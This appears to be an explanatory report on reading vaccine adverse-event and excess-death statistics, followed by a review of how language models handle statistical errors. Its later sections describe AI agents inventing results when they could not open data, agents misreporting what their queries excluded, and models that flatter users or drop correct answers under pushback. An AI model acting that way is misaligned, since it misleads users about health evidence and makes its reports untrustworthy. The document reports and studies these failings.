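The number of adverse-event reports can be higher or lower than the number of people harmed, because many reports describe coincidences and many people never file one. *How to understand data on side effects*, published by Uppsala Monitoring Centre, compares the reports to flags that someone has put up to ask for a closer look. The centre is the organisation behind VigiBase, a global database of such reports.

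### Deaths that would have happened anyway

To judge a number of reports, an assistant first needs to know how many events would have followed the treatment by chance:

expected events = people × background rate × time window

Suppose 10 million older people get a vaccine, and 4% of people their age die each year. The number who would die within 14 days of the dose, even if the syringe held only salt water, is

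10,000,000 × 0.04 × 14/365 ≈ 15,300

Now suppose the reporting system holds 1,500 reports of deaths in those 14 days. One user says the vaccine killed 1,500 people. Another says that 1,500 is only a tenth of the expected number, so the vaccine must be safe. Neither conclusion follows, because nobody knows what share of the deaths people reported:

| What the vaccine did | Deaths within 14 days | Share reported | Reports |
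|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15,300 | 9.8% | 1,500 |
| Killed 1,000 people | 16,300 | 9.2% | 1,500 |
| Killed 5,000 people | 20,300 | 7.4% | 1,500 |

The expected number is also uncertain. Deaths in the first weeks after a dose may be well below 15,300 because of the healthy vaccinee effect, but there will be more if the campaign starts in care homes in January. An assistant should use a background rate for the same ages and season as the vaccinated group, and a time window that matches the reports. If the user has counted deaths at any time after a dose, a 14-day window is far too short.

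The comparison is more informative when reports exceed the expected number. Suppose a million young men get a vaccine and 10 in every 100,000 normally develop myocarditis each year. About two cases would occur by chance in the week after the dose. If the system holds 60 reports from that week, under-reporting can't explain the excess. Duplicates, wrong diagnoses or an inaccurate background rate still could, so someone has to check the cases. But this kind of excess has led regulators to real side effects.

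Users also point to timing, as Johnson did with the deaths within two days. A fast-acting harm would produce a cluster of reports soon after the dose, but so would a tendency to suspect the vaccine more when a death came quickly. In the example, about 1,100 people die each day regardless of the vaccine. If people report 30% of the deaths in the first two days and 6% of those in the next twelve, the system receives about 1,450 reports, and 45% of them are for deaths in the first two days.

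### Multiplying by an under-reporting factor

Many users accept that reports are incomplete and multiply the count by a factor to compensate. Johnson's letter cites a study by Harvard Pilgrim Health Care for the claim that VAERS receives less than 1% of vaccine adverse events. Johnson concluded only that the true number of deaths is unknown. But a user may turn "less than 1%" into "at least 100 times as many" and arrive at 3.9 million deaths.

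Researchers derive such factors by counting the same event in a more complete source, such as hospital records. If the hospitals in a region treated 400 severe allergic reactions after vaccination and the reporting system received 100 reports, the factor is 4, but only for that reaction in that place and period. The Harvard Pilgrim study dates from 2010, a decade before the COVID-19 vaccines, and the figure Johnson took from it covers adverse events in general. Few people report a sore arm, but a doctor whose patient dies the day after a dose is much more likely to file a report, and in this case was required to.

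In the invented example, multiplying the 1,500 reports by 100 gives 150,000 deaths in two weeks, in a group where 15,300 would normally die. The assistant can quickly check whether this is plausible by asking whether the death register shows a tenfold rise.

An under-reporting factor corrects for missing reports, but even a perfect one can't show that the vaccine caused the deaths. If the vaccine is harmless, the right factor is 15,300 / 1,500, or 10.2. Multiplying the 1,500 reports by it correctly gives all 15,300 deaths that followed a dose, but the vaccine caused none of them.

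### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can look for unusual patterns without knowing how many people had a vaccine. They compare the share of its reports that mention an event with the same share for other vaccines:

| | Reports of myocarditis | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | a = 40 | b = 9,960 |
| All other vaccines | c = 50 | d = 49,950 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

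PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40 / 10,000) / (50 / 50,000) = 4

Myocarditis makes up four times as large a share of the reports for the new vaccine, which is a good reason to investigate. But it doesn't mean that the vaccine quadruples the risk, because the PRR is calculated only from reports and doesn't account for how many people were vaccinated or stayed healthy. If a news story prompts another 10,000 reports of sore arms after the new vaccine, the PRR falls to 2, even though the number of myocarditis cases hasn't changed. A low PRR doesn't prove safety either, because a vaccine that doubled every kind of harm could have a PRR of 1 for all of them.

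The PRR is especially likely to mislead for deaths. Many other vaccines are given mainly to children, who rarely die, so even a harmless vaccine for 80-year-olds would have a high PRR for death. The analyst should at least compare reports about people of similar age and check whether the same reporting requirements applied.

Signals can also disappear. Suppose the comparison group includes a second new vaccine with the same side effect, so that 450 of its 50,000 reports mention myocarditis instead of 50. The ratio drops from 4 to 0.44. Statisticians call this masking, and it is central to a dispute about the FDA. In a second letter, Johnson (2026) says that Ana Szarfman, an FDA expert on data mining, warned senior officials about masking on 1 March 2021 and showed them a newer algorithm. Later that month, the algorithm found 49 examples of extreme masking and more than 20 statistically significant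 signals, including sudden cardiac death and pulmonary infarction. According to Johnson, officials told Szarfman to stop and kept using the old method.

If that account is right, the FDA ignored a known weakness in its own early-warning system. But a signal that emerges after correcting for masking still describes only a pattern in reports. Pulmonary infarction, for example, usually results from a clot in the lung, and the FDA staff review cites several large population studies that found no association between mRNA vaccines and such clots. The twenty signals are leads to investigate in better data. American agencies commonly use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on health care organisations' records and so includes people who had no adverse event.

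### Comparing people with themselves

With dated medical records, an analyst can use a self-controlled case series. The method includes only people who had the event, and tests whether it happened disproportionately often in a risk period after the dose:

rate ratio = (events in risk period / days in risk period) / (events at other times / other days)

Suppose 100 people each had one dose and developed myocarditis during a 100-day study, and the risk period is the 10 days after the dose. By chance, about 10 cases would fall in those days. If 25 do, the ratio of the daily rate in the risk period to the rate on other days is (25/10) / (75/90), or 3. Each person is compared with themselves, so stable traits such as sex, genes, wealth and long-standing illness cancel out, even if nobody recorded them. Factors that change during the study, such as a winter wave of infection, can still distort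 the ratio. People also postpone a dose when they feel ill, so they are unusually healthy in the days just before it, and analysts often exclude those days.

When the event is death, the basic form of the method brings back immortal time bias. Suppose everyone in a study gets an inert vaccine on day 50 of 100, and afterwards one person dies each day. The 10-day risk period has 10 deaths. The other 90 days have only 40, because nobody died before the dose. The rate ratio is (10/10) / (40/90) = 2.25, so the inert vaccine appears to more than double the risk of death.

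Using only the time after the dose solves this, because 10 deaths in 10 days and 40 deaths in 40 days give a ratio of 1. The analyst also has to count days up to the planned end of the study, even for people who died earlier. The healthy vaccinee effect still hides harm in this comparison. If people who have just had a dose would normally die at half their later rate, a vaccine that doubled their risk in those days would also give a ratio of 1.

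### "Two deaths for every three lives saved"

On 24 June 2021 the journal Vaccines published a paper by Harald Walach, Rainer Klement and Wouter Aukema that compared deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines with deaths caused by them. Ernst (2021), in *Covid 19 vaccinations prof Walach wants to dampen the enthusiasm*, quotes the abstract, which gives enough figures to redo the calculation:

- From an Israeli field study, the authors estimated that preventing one death took 16,000 vaccinations. That is 100,000 / 16,000, or 6.25 deaths prevented per 100,000.
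- From Lareb's database, they took 4.11 "fatal side effects" per 100,000 vaccinations.
- 4.11 / 6.25 is 0.66, or about two deaths inflicted for every three prevented.

The paper's own estimate of the benefit was very uncertain. Its interval was 9,000 to 50,000 vaccinations per death prevented, which puts the ratio anywhere between 0.37 and 2.1. The paper used data from the Netherlands because the reporting rate there was so high, assuming that differences between countries reflected reporting standards. That was a reasonable guess about completeness, but a more complete register also contains more events that followed vaccination by chance.

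The day after the paper appeared, Lareb's research director, Eugène van Puijenbroek, asked the journal to retract it, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. Lareb collects reports of deaths after vaccination from any cause. Some of the people in its files had died of COVID-19 after a single dose, and the paper counted their deaths as caused by the vaccine.

The deaths in the 4.11 reports could all be coincidences. Even if only 1% of vaccinated people would normally die in a year, far below the rate for old people, 38 in every 100,000 would die within 14 days of a dose by chance. The vaccine could also have caused some of the reported deaths, and the count alone can't show whether it did.

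The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2021) on 28 June. Two days later, the commentator Liz Wheeler told a large Facebook audience that a peer-reviewed study had shown two deaths for every three lives saved. She did not mention the notice (Kertscher, 2021, *Journal discredits study it published claiming a COVID-19 vaccine causes deaths*). Several members of the editorial board resigned (Wise, 2021, *Covid-19*). In the *Retraction* (2021) of 2 July, the editors explained that a reported death may have nothing to do with the vaccine. They also rejected the paper's statement that medical specialists had certified the fatal cases.

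Walach, Klement and Aukema did not agree to the retraction. In *Response to „Incorrect use of data..” by Prof. Dr. Eugène van Puijenbroek* (2021), they conceded that self-reported data are far from foolproof but called them "the only data we have". They told Retraction Watch, "We used imperfect data correctly." Their complaint about the lack of better monitoring had some merit, but the fault lay in how they relabelled Lareb's reports, which were a fair record of what people had suspected. According to Science Feedback's *Retracted study misused statistics and adverse event reports*, they called them "deaths by vaccination" in one place.

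They republished the paper elsewhere and returned to the argument in *The risk‐benefit ratio of Covid‐19 vaccines* (Walach, Klement and Aukema, 2022). This time they estimated the benefit from six months of Pfizer's trial, in which two of 21,921 people on placebo and one of 21,926 vaccinated people died of COVID-19. The difference is 4.56 per 100,000, or one death prevented per 21,916 people vaccinated. They put the harm at two to four deaths per 100,000 vaccinations, based on German and Dutch reports, and concluded that vaccination might cause two to four deaths for every five it prevented.

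The new benefit figure depends on a difference of one death. The authors also ignored the trial's own evidence on harm, which needs no background rates because the trial had a randomised control group. Apart from COVID-19 deaths, 14 vaccinated people died and 12 on placebo. Chance could easily produce that gap, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 36 fewer deaths per 100,000 people among the vaccinated to 55 more. The trial was far too small to detect either the benefit or the harm they were weighing. They also compared a benefit per person with reports that appear to be per dose. With two doses each, reports per person would roughly double, so the mismatch favoured the vaccine.

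### The FDA and the deaths of children

Instead of counting reports, experts can read each case and judge how likely it is that the vaccine was responsible. Doctors in Norway did this for 100 nursing-home residents who had died after vaccination. According to Science Norway, they thought the vaccine had probably caused 10 of the deaths and possibly 26 more, but stressed that these conclusions were very uncertain. A similar review in the United States led to a dispute that was still going on in November 2026.

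On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of vaccines, told staff in *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025) that "at least 10 children have died after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He said that career staff had reached this figure after analysing 96 reports. He considered it an underestimate, because reporting to VAERS is voluntary and many people abandon its tedious form. He also argued that healthy boys had faced the highest risk of myocarditis and very little risk from COVID-19, and that nobody had reliable trial data on whether vaccination saved children's lives. He used the deaths to justify stricter rules for approving vaccines.

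Critics objected that Prasad had given no details of the cases. Twelve former FDA commissioners wrote that staff had already reviewed the reported deaths and drawn different conclusions, according to FactCheck.org's *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who once oversaw VAERS at the FDA, questioned including "possible" cases, because nobody can prove that a vaccine did not contribute to a death.

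The staff finished their review a week after Prasad's message. They had sorted the 96 deaths with a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre:

| Category | Meaning, in short | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, and nothing else can explain it | 0 |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, and another cause is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain it | 5 |
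| Unlikely | Improbable timing, or other plausible explanations | 62 |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information | 27 |

The seven children in the probable and possible groups were 7 to 16 years old. All had died of heart conditions after the Pfizer vaccine, five of them with myocarditis, and all had an autopsy. The staff warned that lay readers easily mistake "possible" for "related", which is how Prasad had used it. The staff also recommended that mRNA vaccine labels warn of "myocarditis with fatal outcomes".

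Prasad's figure of ten was a real but provisional count. Johnson found that staff had initially classified ten deaths as probable or possible, then moved three to "unlikely" or "unassessable". The released review still has a heading that lists two probable and eight possible cases, apparently left over from a draft.

Johnson wants to know why the count fell. *FDA Spun Autopsy Results to Downplay Covid “Vaccine” Deaths in Kids* (Kopp, 2026) reports that staff downgraded two cases partly because tests had found parvovirus, which can itself cause myocarditis. James Gill, the pathologist who examined two of the boys who died, called the virus a red herring because about half of all people carry traces of it and the damage it causes looks different under a microscope. The staff knew that the virus also turns up in healthy hearts, and wrote that it made the cause hard to determine. Experts can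 disagree about such a case without anyone spinning the results, and the staff had warned that this scale depends on subjective judgement.

Some of the criticism of Prasad also overreached. Inside Medicine's *Scoop*, which first reported the staff's figures, put the true number of deaths between zero and seven. But the vaccine might also have caused deaths among the 27 unassessable cases, or deaths that nobody reported. The article also divided the seven deaths by 138 million doses to get a risk of at most one in 19.7 million. Those doses were for children under 12, and six of the seven children who died were 12 or older. The 138 million also counts every dose that manufacturers distributed, whether or not anyone received it. That is almost three doses for every American child under 12, and many of those children never had one. The staff had said that such figures can't serve as a true denominator.

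FactCheck.org's comparison of the deaths with the roughly 2,000 American children who have died of COVID-19 is also less decisive than it looks. Prasad had a point in calling it the wrong comparison, because a vaccine's benefit is the number of deaths it prevents, and some of those children died before a vaccine was available to them.

The staff quote a rate of 0.3 to 3.6 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 people under 35 each year. At that rate, if 10 million teenagers had two doses each, between 1 and 14 of them would die this way within a week of a dose by chance. Seven deaths fall within that range, so any evidence of a link to the doses has to come from what the autopsies found in the hearts.

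The two sides are closer on the main medical point than their language suggests. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, the physician Jake Scott argued that the review does not support Prasad's message, but called fatal myocarditis after mRNA vaccination "rare but real" and defended the proposed warning. Scott also cited a French study that found no in-hospital deaths among 558 recently vaccinated patients with myocarditis. FactCheck.org mentions a Korean study that identified 21 deaths from vaccine-related myocarditis among 44 million vaccinated people, or about one in two million.

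The FDA has apparently not acted on its staff's advice. *COVID coverup* (Thacker, 2026), a strongly partisan article, reported in October that there was still no new warning. The following month, Johnson released another internal memo, in which staff reviewed 88 deaths among young adults and judged three possibly related to an mRNA vaccine. All three were women aged 19 to 21 who developed myocarditis after a second dose, according to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026).

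If a user writes that the FDA has admitted the vaccine killed ten children, an assistant can reply that FDA staff concluded there were two probable and five possible cases, and thought these serious enough for a new warning. It should give the same figures to a user who insists that all 96 deaths were coincidences.

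## How well language models detect statistical errors

Handling an error in a user's analysis takes three abilities that don't always go together: understanding the error when someone names it, noticing it when nobody does, and correcting it in code. The invented country where vaccinated people died more often overall but less often within each age group is an example of Simpson's paradox. Most assistants can define the paradox, but a useful one also has to suspect it when a user uploads the file and asks only whether vaccinated people died more often, and then write code that splits the deaths by age without miscounting them.

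### Errors that someone has already named

Models do well when a prompt tells them which check to run. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models the results of four published observational studies and asked for E-values, which measure how robust a result is to hidden confounding, without providing the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 values exactly right, and DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

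The models' interpretations of the values varied more. For an E-value of 1.32, from a study of weight loss and back pain, Claude's answer on whether hidden confounding explained the result was "highly likely", while the other three models' answer was "possibly". DeepSeek's answer was "possibly" for all 11 results, including one with an E-value of 4.25, so its answers were useless for distinguishing fragile results from sturdy ones.

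A model may not apply a statistical principle even when the prompt states it. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) told ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about an experiment in which one group of cancer patients lived for 8.2 months on average and another for 7.5, then asked which group had lived longer. They varied only the p-value. Although the averages in the question gave the answer, the models' answers to this and two similar questions tended to change when the p-value crossed 0.05 or 0.10. The answers didn't improve, and arguably got worse, when the prompt included the American Statistical Association's warning against relying on such thresholds. Newer models may do better, but the mistake is worth watching for, because an assistant that makes it will tell a user with a p-value of 0.06 that there were no excess deaths.

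### CausalPitfalls: removing the hints

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on being told what to look for. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 challenges in six categories: confounding, experiments, counterfactuals, indirect effects, working out what causes what, and applying a finding to a different population. Each challenge has five datasets, making 75 in total, and each dataset has more than 500 records. Du and colleagues simulated the data from their own equations, so they knew the true effects.

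Each challenge also has five versions of its question, with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The middle version tells the model only to account for relevant confounders. The hardest version asks whether the treatment affects the outcome, with no hints.

Ten models answered in two ways, by reading the raw data and by writing code and then interpreting its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Three PhD students in statistics regraded 150 of them, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score:

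| Hints in the question | Score without code | Score with code |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Many | 54.1% | 49.7% |
| Some | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Few | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| None | 17.8% | 32.8% |

Code made little difference when the question pointed to the problem, but it nearly doubled the score when the question gave no hints. Part of the decline may be due to the grading, because the easiest questions ask for adjusted rates and confidence intervals, which a model may leave out unless asked. But users with a spreadsheet rarely ask for them either.

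Code helped most with confounding, where o4-mini's score rose from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1's from 17% to 47%. It didn't help models that couldn't program well. The average score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 14% to 8% because its scripts often failed.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a name could override the data. They simulated the health effects of a drink and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whether the data showed benefit or harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but judged the drink beneficial every time, so each model was right in only two of the four cases. "Vaccine" is a far more loaded label than "UltraSugar" and could bias a model in either direction. An assistant can guard against this by renaming the vaccine column "treatment A" and having a fresh session interpret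 the results.

In another test, the models had to determine whether real figures on research grants in the Netherlands showed a bias in favour of men. Every model got it wrong. Some attributed the raw differences in success rates to gender, and others to Simpson's paradox. The paradox didn't apply, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields. After a correction for the number of fields compared, none of the fields showed statistical evidence of bias, though this doesn't prove that the funder was fair.

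### What newer models still miss

Newer models have replaced all ten, and nobody appears to have published CausalPitfalls results for the current ones. But other tests from 2026 suggest that models are still much better at answering a well-posed causal question than at working out what to ask.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the two skills separately. In one part of its benchmark, ACED-Bench, the question specifies which comparison to make, and the model only has to gather data from a simulated world and interpret them. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the basic questions of this kind in at least one set-up.

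The other part describes a production system, such as a greenhouse, whose output has dropped. The agent can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls, and it passes if it explains the cause correctly and recommends a fix that works. Chen and colleagues assigned the role of each control at random, so background knowledge is little help. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best at answering specified questions, passed in less than 4%.

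No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. This is discouraging for excess-death claims, since a heatwave and a wave of infection can easily coincide. Poor record-keeping also held some agents back. They normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed them the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

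The comparison with health records is imperfect, because a user with a death register can't run experiments. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) came closer in *CausalDS*, which gave agents a written scenario and a fixed table of data, some of it measured with error. For some questions, the data could not determine the effect, and the correct response was to say so. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the right-or-wrong questions correct on an exam modelled on real datasets. But some models that solved nearly every answerable problem gave answers to about half of the unanswerable ones. A user who supplies only a national chart of deaths and asks how many people the vaccine killed is asking this kind of unanswerable question.

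The agents were also overconfident about their estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval was too narrow.

Recent results on Simpson's paradox are mixed. *CausalGame* (2026) has agents investigate simulated worlds, two of which are built around the paradox. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81 and 76 on these two, while GPT-5.5 scored 49 and 58, with wide variation between runs on the first world.

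### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

An assistant that notices a problem still has to fix it correctly. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 statistical tasks in three programming languages. Chatbots that wrote a script without running it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 97% for agents that could run and revise their code.

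The agents eliminated almost all loud failures, in which the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong number. These figures imply that silent failures fell from roughly 6 in 100 attempts to 3. At that rate, if an analysis involves ten such tasks and the errors are independent, about one analysis in four will contain a silent error. The count-for-sum mistake in the military database was a silent failure.

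Silent errors can also come from misunderstanding the task. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. It also warns that an agent may say in its explanation that it excluded records that its query included. A user therefore needs to see the query itself to check the work.

Stale data cause similar problems. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents faulty information, some of it stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The strongest agent, DeepSeek, passed 29 of the 40 tests with these faults and 76 of the other 80. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave a figure from the 2011 census, although the data included the year. An outdated population figure for a growing country would make its calculated death rate too high.

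The main difficulty for language models is often statistical reasoning rather than programming. On the 30 open-ended tasks in *StatABench* (2026), advanced agent systems scored only 61.86 out of 100. Most of the differences between models came from statistical failures, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or misinterpreting the result.

### Finding flaws in published papers

Reviewing a paper is closer to critiquing a user's claim, because the model has to find the flaws in someone else's work. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any system, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

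*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) similarly found that models checking clinical trial reports could confirm what a report contained but were poor at detecting what it left out. This is a serious limitation for health claims, because the worst problem with a user's file may be missing information. The leaked New Zealand records contained no unvaccinated people, and a spreadsheet won't show how many other outcomes the user tried first.

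Models also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 planted errors, and Litvak did not check whether the rest were valid. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had the AI reviewers examine the original versions. They checked the problems reported in the originals, and for most systems fewer than 10% were clearly false. But among the leading systems' complaints about mathematics, 30% were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers. An assistant should therefore redo a calculation before telling a user that it is wrong.

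The evidence from health research is thinner and involves older models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with human experts on papers about microbes and cancer. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and both found only one, a miscalculated percentage. Three models found errors that the human had missed, but two of them also reported invented or distorted errors.

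Researchers who combine studies in a review rate each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design is to have distorted the result. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of a group of industrial chemicals. Humans had already picked out the relevant passages, so the model only had to judge them. It matched the agreed rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for human reviewers. Its kappa was 0.199, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

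Language models' accuracy depends heavily on the type of rating. According to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, earlier researchers reported accuracy above 85% with a simple checklist, but as low as 57% on parts of a more complex tool that requires judgement. Deciding whether an untreated group is a fair comparison for a treated one is much more like using the complex tool.

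### Assigning ICD codes

Models are bad at producing diagnosis codes from memory. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), Llama 3 70B scored 0.18 out of 1 for exact codes before training on synthetic medical records and 0.70 after, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing codes.

Many mistakes are near misses, as *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found with earlier models. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model that had the descriptions of all the correct codes still scored only 44 out of 100, because it had to turn the descriptions into codes itself. A program that looked codes up in an index did better. In one case the model wrote M54.50 for low back pain when the expected code was M54.5. American clinics switched from M54.5 to M54.50 in October 2021, so the right code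 depends on the date of the record. An assistant should check every code against the code list for the year of the record, because a near miss can drop thousands of visits from a count without anyone noticing.

*Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* reports that a model predicted the provisional underlying cause of death with 95% accuracy but the final cause with only 63%. Officials revise the provisional cause using administrative data, so an assistant that recodes a user's death certificates should not assume its totals will match the national ones.

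### The missing benchmark

None of these benchmarks requires a model to check a user's own excess-death or adverse-event analysis, and we found no other benchmark that does. *EpiQAL* (2026) asks questions about epidemiology papers but acknowledges that its controls do not separate epidemiological reasoning from general scientific reading.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the relevant errors. Its 5,147 cases include the ecological fallacy, neglect of base rates, Simpson's paradox and healthy user bias, which is closely related to the healthy vaccinee effect. They also include valid studies, so a model can't score well by rejecting everything. Geng and colleagues distinguish detecting a flaw from correcting the verdict, because a model may mention confounding and still endorse the causal claim. But each case is a short written description that contains everything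 the model needs, so the model doesn't have to open a file, notice that the final month of data is incomplete or work out that a code changed.

Researchers could fairly easily build a closer test with the method that Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues used. They could take a public death register, prepare sound analyses of it, and plant errors in some of them, such as using a partial year of data, or a five-year average for an ageing population. They could leave other analyses untouched to measure false alarms, and include some in which the treatment did cause harm. Until someone does this, the best available scores come from tests involving greenhouses, psychology papers and fictional drinks, and are only a rough guide to how an assistant will handle vaccination records.

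### Same data, different verdicts

Two assistants can reach opposite verdicts without either making an obvious error. Every analysis follows a specification, a complete set of choices about data, variables, model and test, and several specifications are usually defensible. In an earlier study of human researchers, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

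Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of experiment with AI agents. Four models analysed the red-card data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and survey data on television news and political views. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other choices to the agents. An AI auditor then rejected runs with serious methodological faults, and 3,303 of 4,946 runs passed.

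The analyses that passed the auditor's review still disagreed, and for the television data their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Changing the prompt from the most sceptical wording to the one that most strongly encouraged the agent to confirm the hypothesis changed the share of analyses supporting it by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Even with the auditor removing bad analyses, someone could still run many acceptable ones and report their favourite.

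In some early runs, agents that couldn't open the data file still wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated the published answer to the red-card question from memory. Similarly, because models are trained on so much text about COVID-19 vaccines, an assistant could repeat the accepted conclusion, or a well-known critic's, and present it as a finding from the user's data.

One more analysis that agrees with the user therefore adds little. As with baselines, running several reasonable specifications is more informative, but the assistant should choose them before seeing their results and report how many support the claim.

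### Computing as well as reading

An assistant that has the tools to check a calculation may not use them. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on the same astrophysics papers, with the same model and tools but different prompts. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, the agent wrote no multi-line scripts and found 29% of the planted errors, no better than the same model without tools, which found 37%. When the prompt gave detailed instructions on what to verify, the agent wrote 21 multi-line scripts and found 61% of the errors. Its detection rate for numerical errors rose from 42% to 91%.

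The instructions worked only partly. Claude Code never opened the cited papers, although it had access to them, and it missed most of the errors that misrepresented a source. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to retrieve the cited papers, detected 47% of these errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code, which suggests that requiring a check is more dependable than leaving it optional.

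This suggests that an assistant with a user's file should run a fixed set of calculations before it draws conclusions. If it always computes death rates for the whole population, then by age group and by month, Simpson's paradox will appear in the output even if the model would not have checked for it. Fixed routines can perform nearly as well as AI agents. In ACED-Bench, a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for the best AI agent.

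A routine of this kind can only split the data by recorded variables. It will not reveal that dying people missed their appointments, or that the file has no unvaccinated people in it. The assistant has to ask the user where the file came from and who is missing from it. AI reviewers overlook these kinds of omission most.

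## How a user's wishes change a model's conclusions

An assistant can do every calculation correctly and still reach a conclusion because the user wanted it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which includes choosing suitable methods and testing their assumptions, from integrity, which fails when pressure or a preferred answer changes the conclusion. Most writing about unreliable research assumes that researchers are capable enough but give in to pressure. Users can't assume that a language model has either intelligence or integrity.

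### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their replies. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reward models commonly use this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

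Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, raters have a 60% chance of choosing the one that agrees with the user. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually balances high scores against staying close to the model's earlier behaviour, and a setting called β controls how much weight staying close gets. In theory, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1 and the model initially agrees half the time, it ends up agreeing about 98% of the time.

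Raters also reward accuracy, which discourages a model from agreeing with a user when raters can tell that the user is wrong. But few raters could spot a bad baseline in an excess-death claim.

Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because the updated model flattered people. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

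In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and changed only the phrasing. When the user said the choice was already settled and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Newer models have learned to resist one way of seeking agreement. Adding "right?" to the claim made Claude Fable 5 agree 32 points less often than a neutral question did, but adding a hesitant "maybe?" made it agree 14 points more often. Neither name for the cat is wrong, so agreeing is not an error here. Still, a model that consistently discounted the user's preference would not react so differently to these two words.

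Parikh also tested four families of open models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. After the later stages, which include training on preferences, all four agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 10 to 28 points. None of them did before those stages.

### Giving up a correct answer

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro respond when a user disputes their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models moved to the user's position in 58.2% of cases. In 43.5% of all cases they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in 14.7% they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Challenges that included a citation caused the most changes from right to wrong.

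*SycEval* counts both kinds of change as sycophancy, although users would want a model to correct a mistake. The 14.7% is therefore the more useful figure, though it describes models that developers have long since replaced. The citation result still matters as a warning, because people who dispute official health figures often cite papers. An assistant has to check what a paper found before changing its conclusion.

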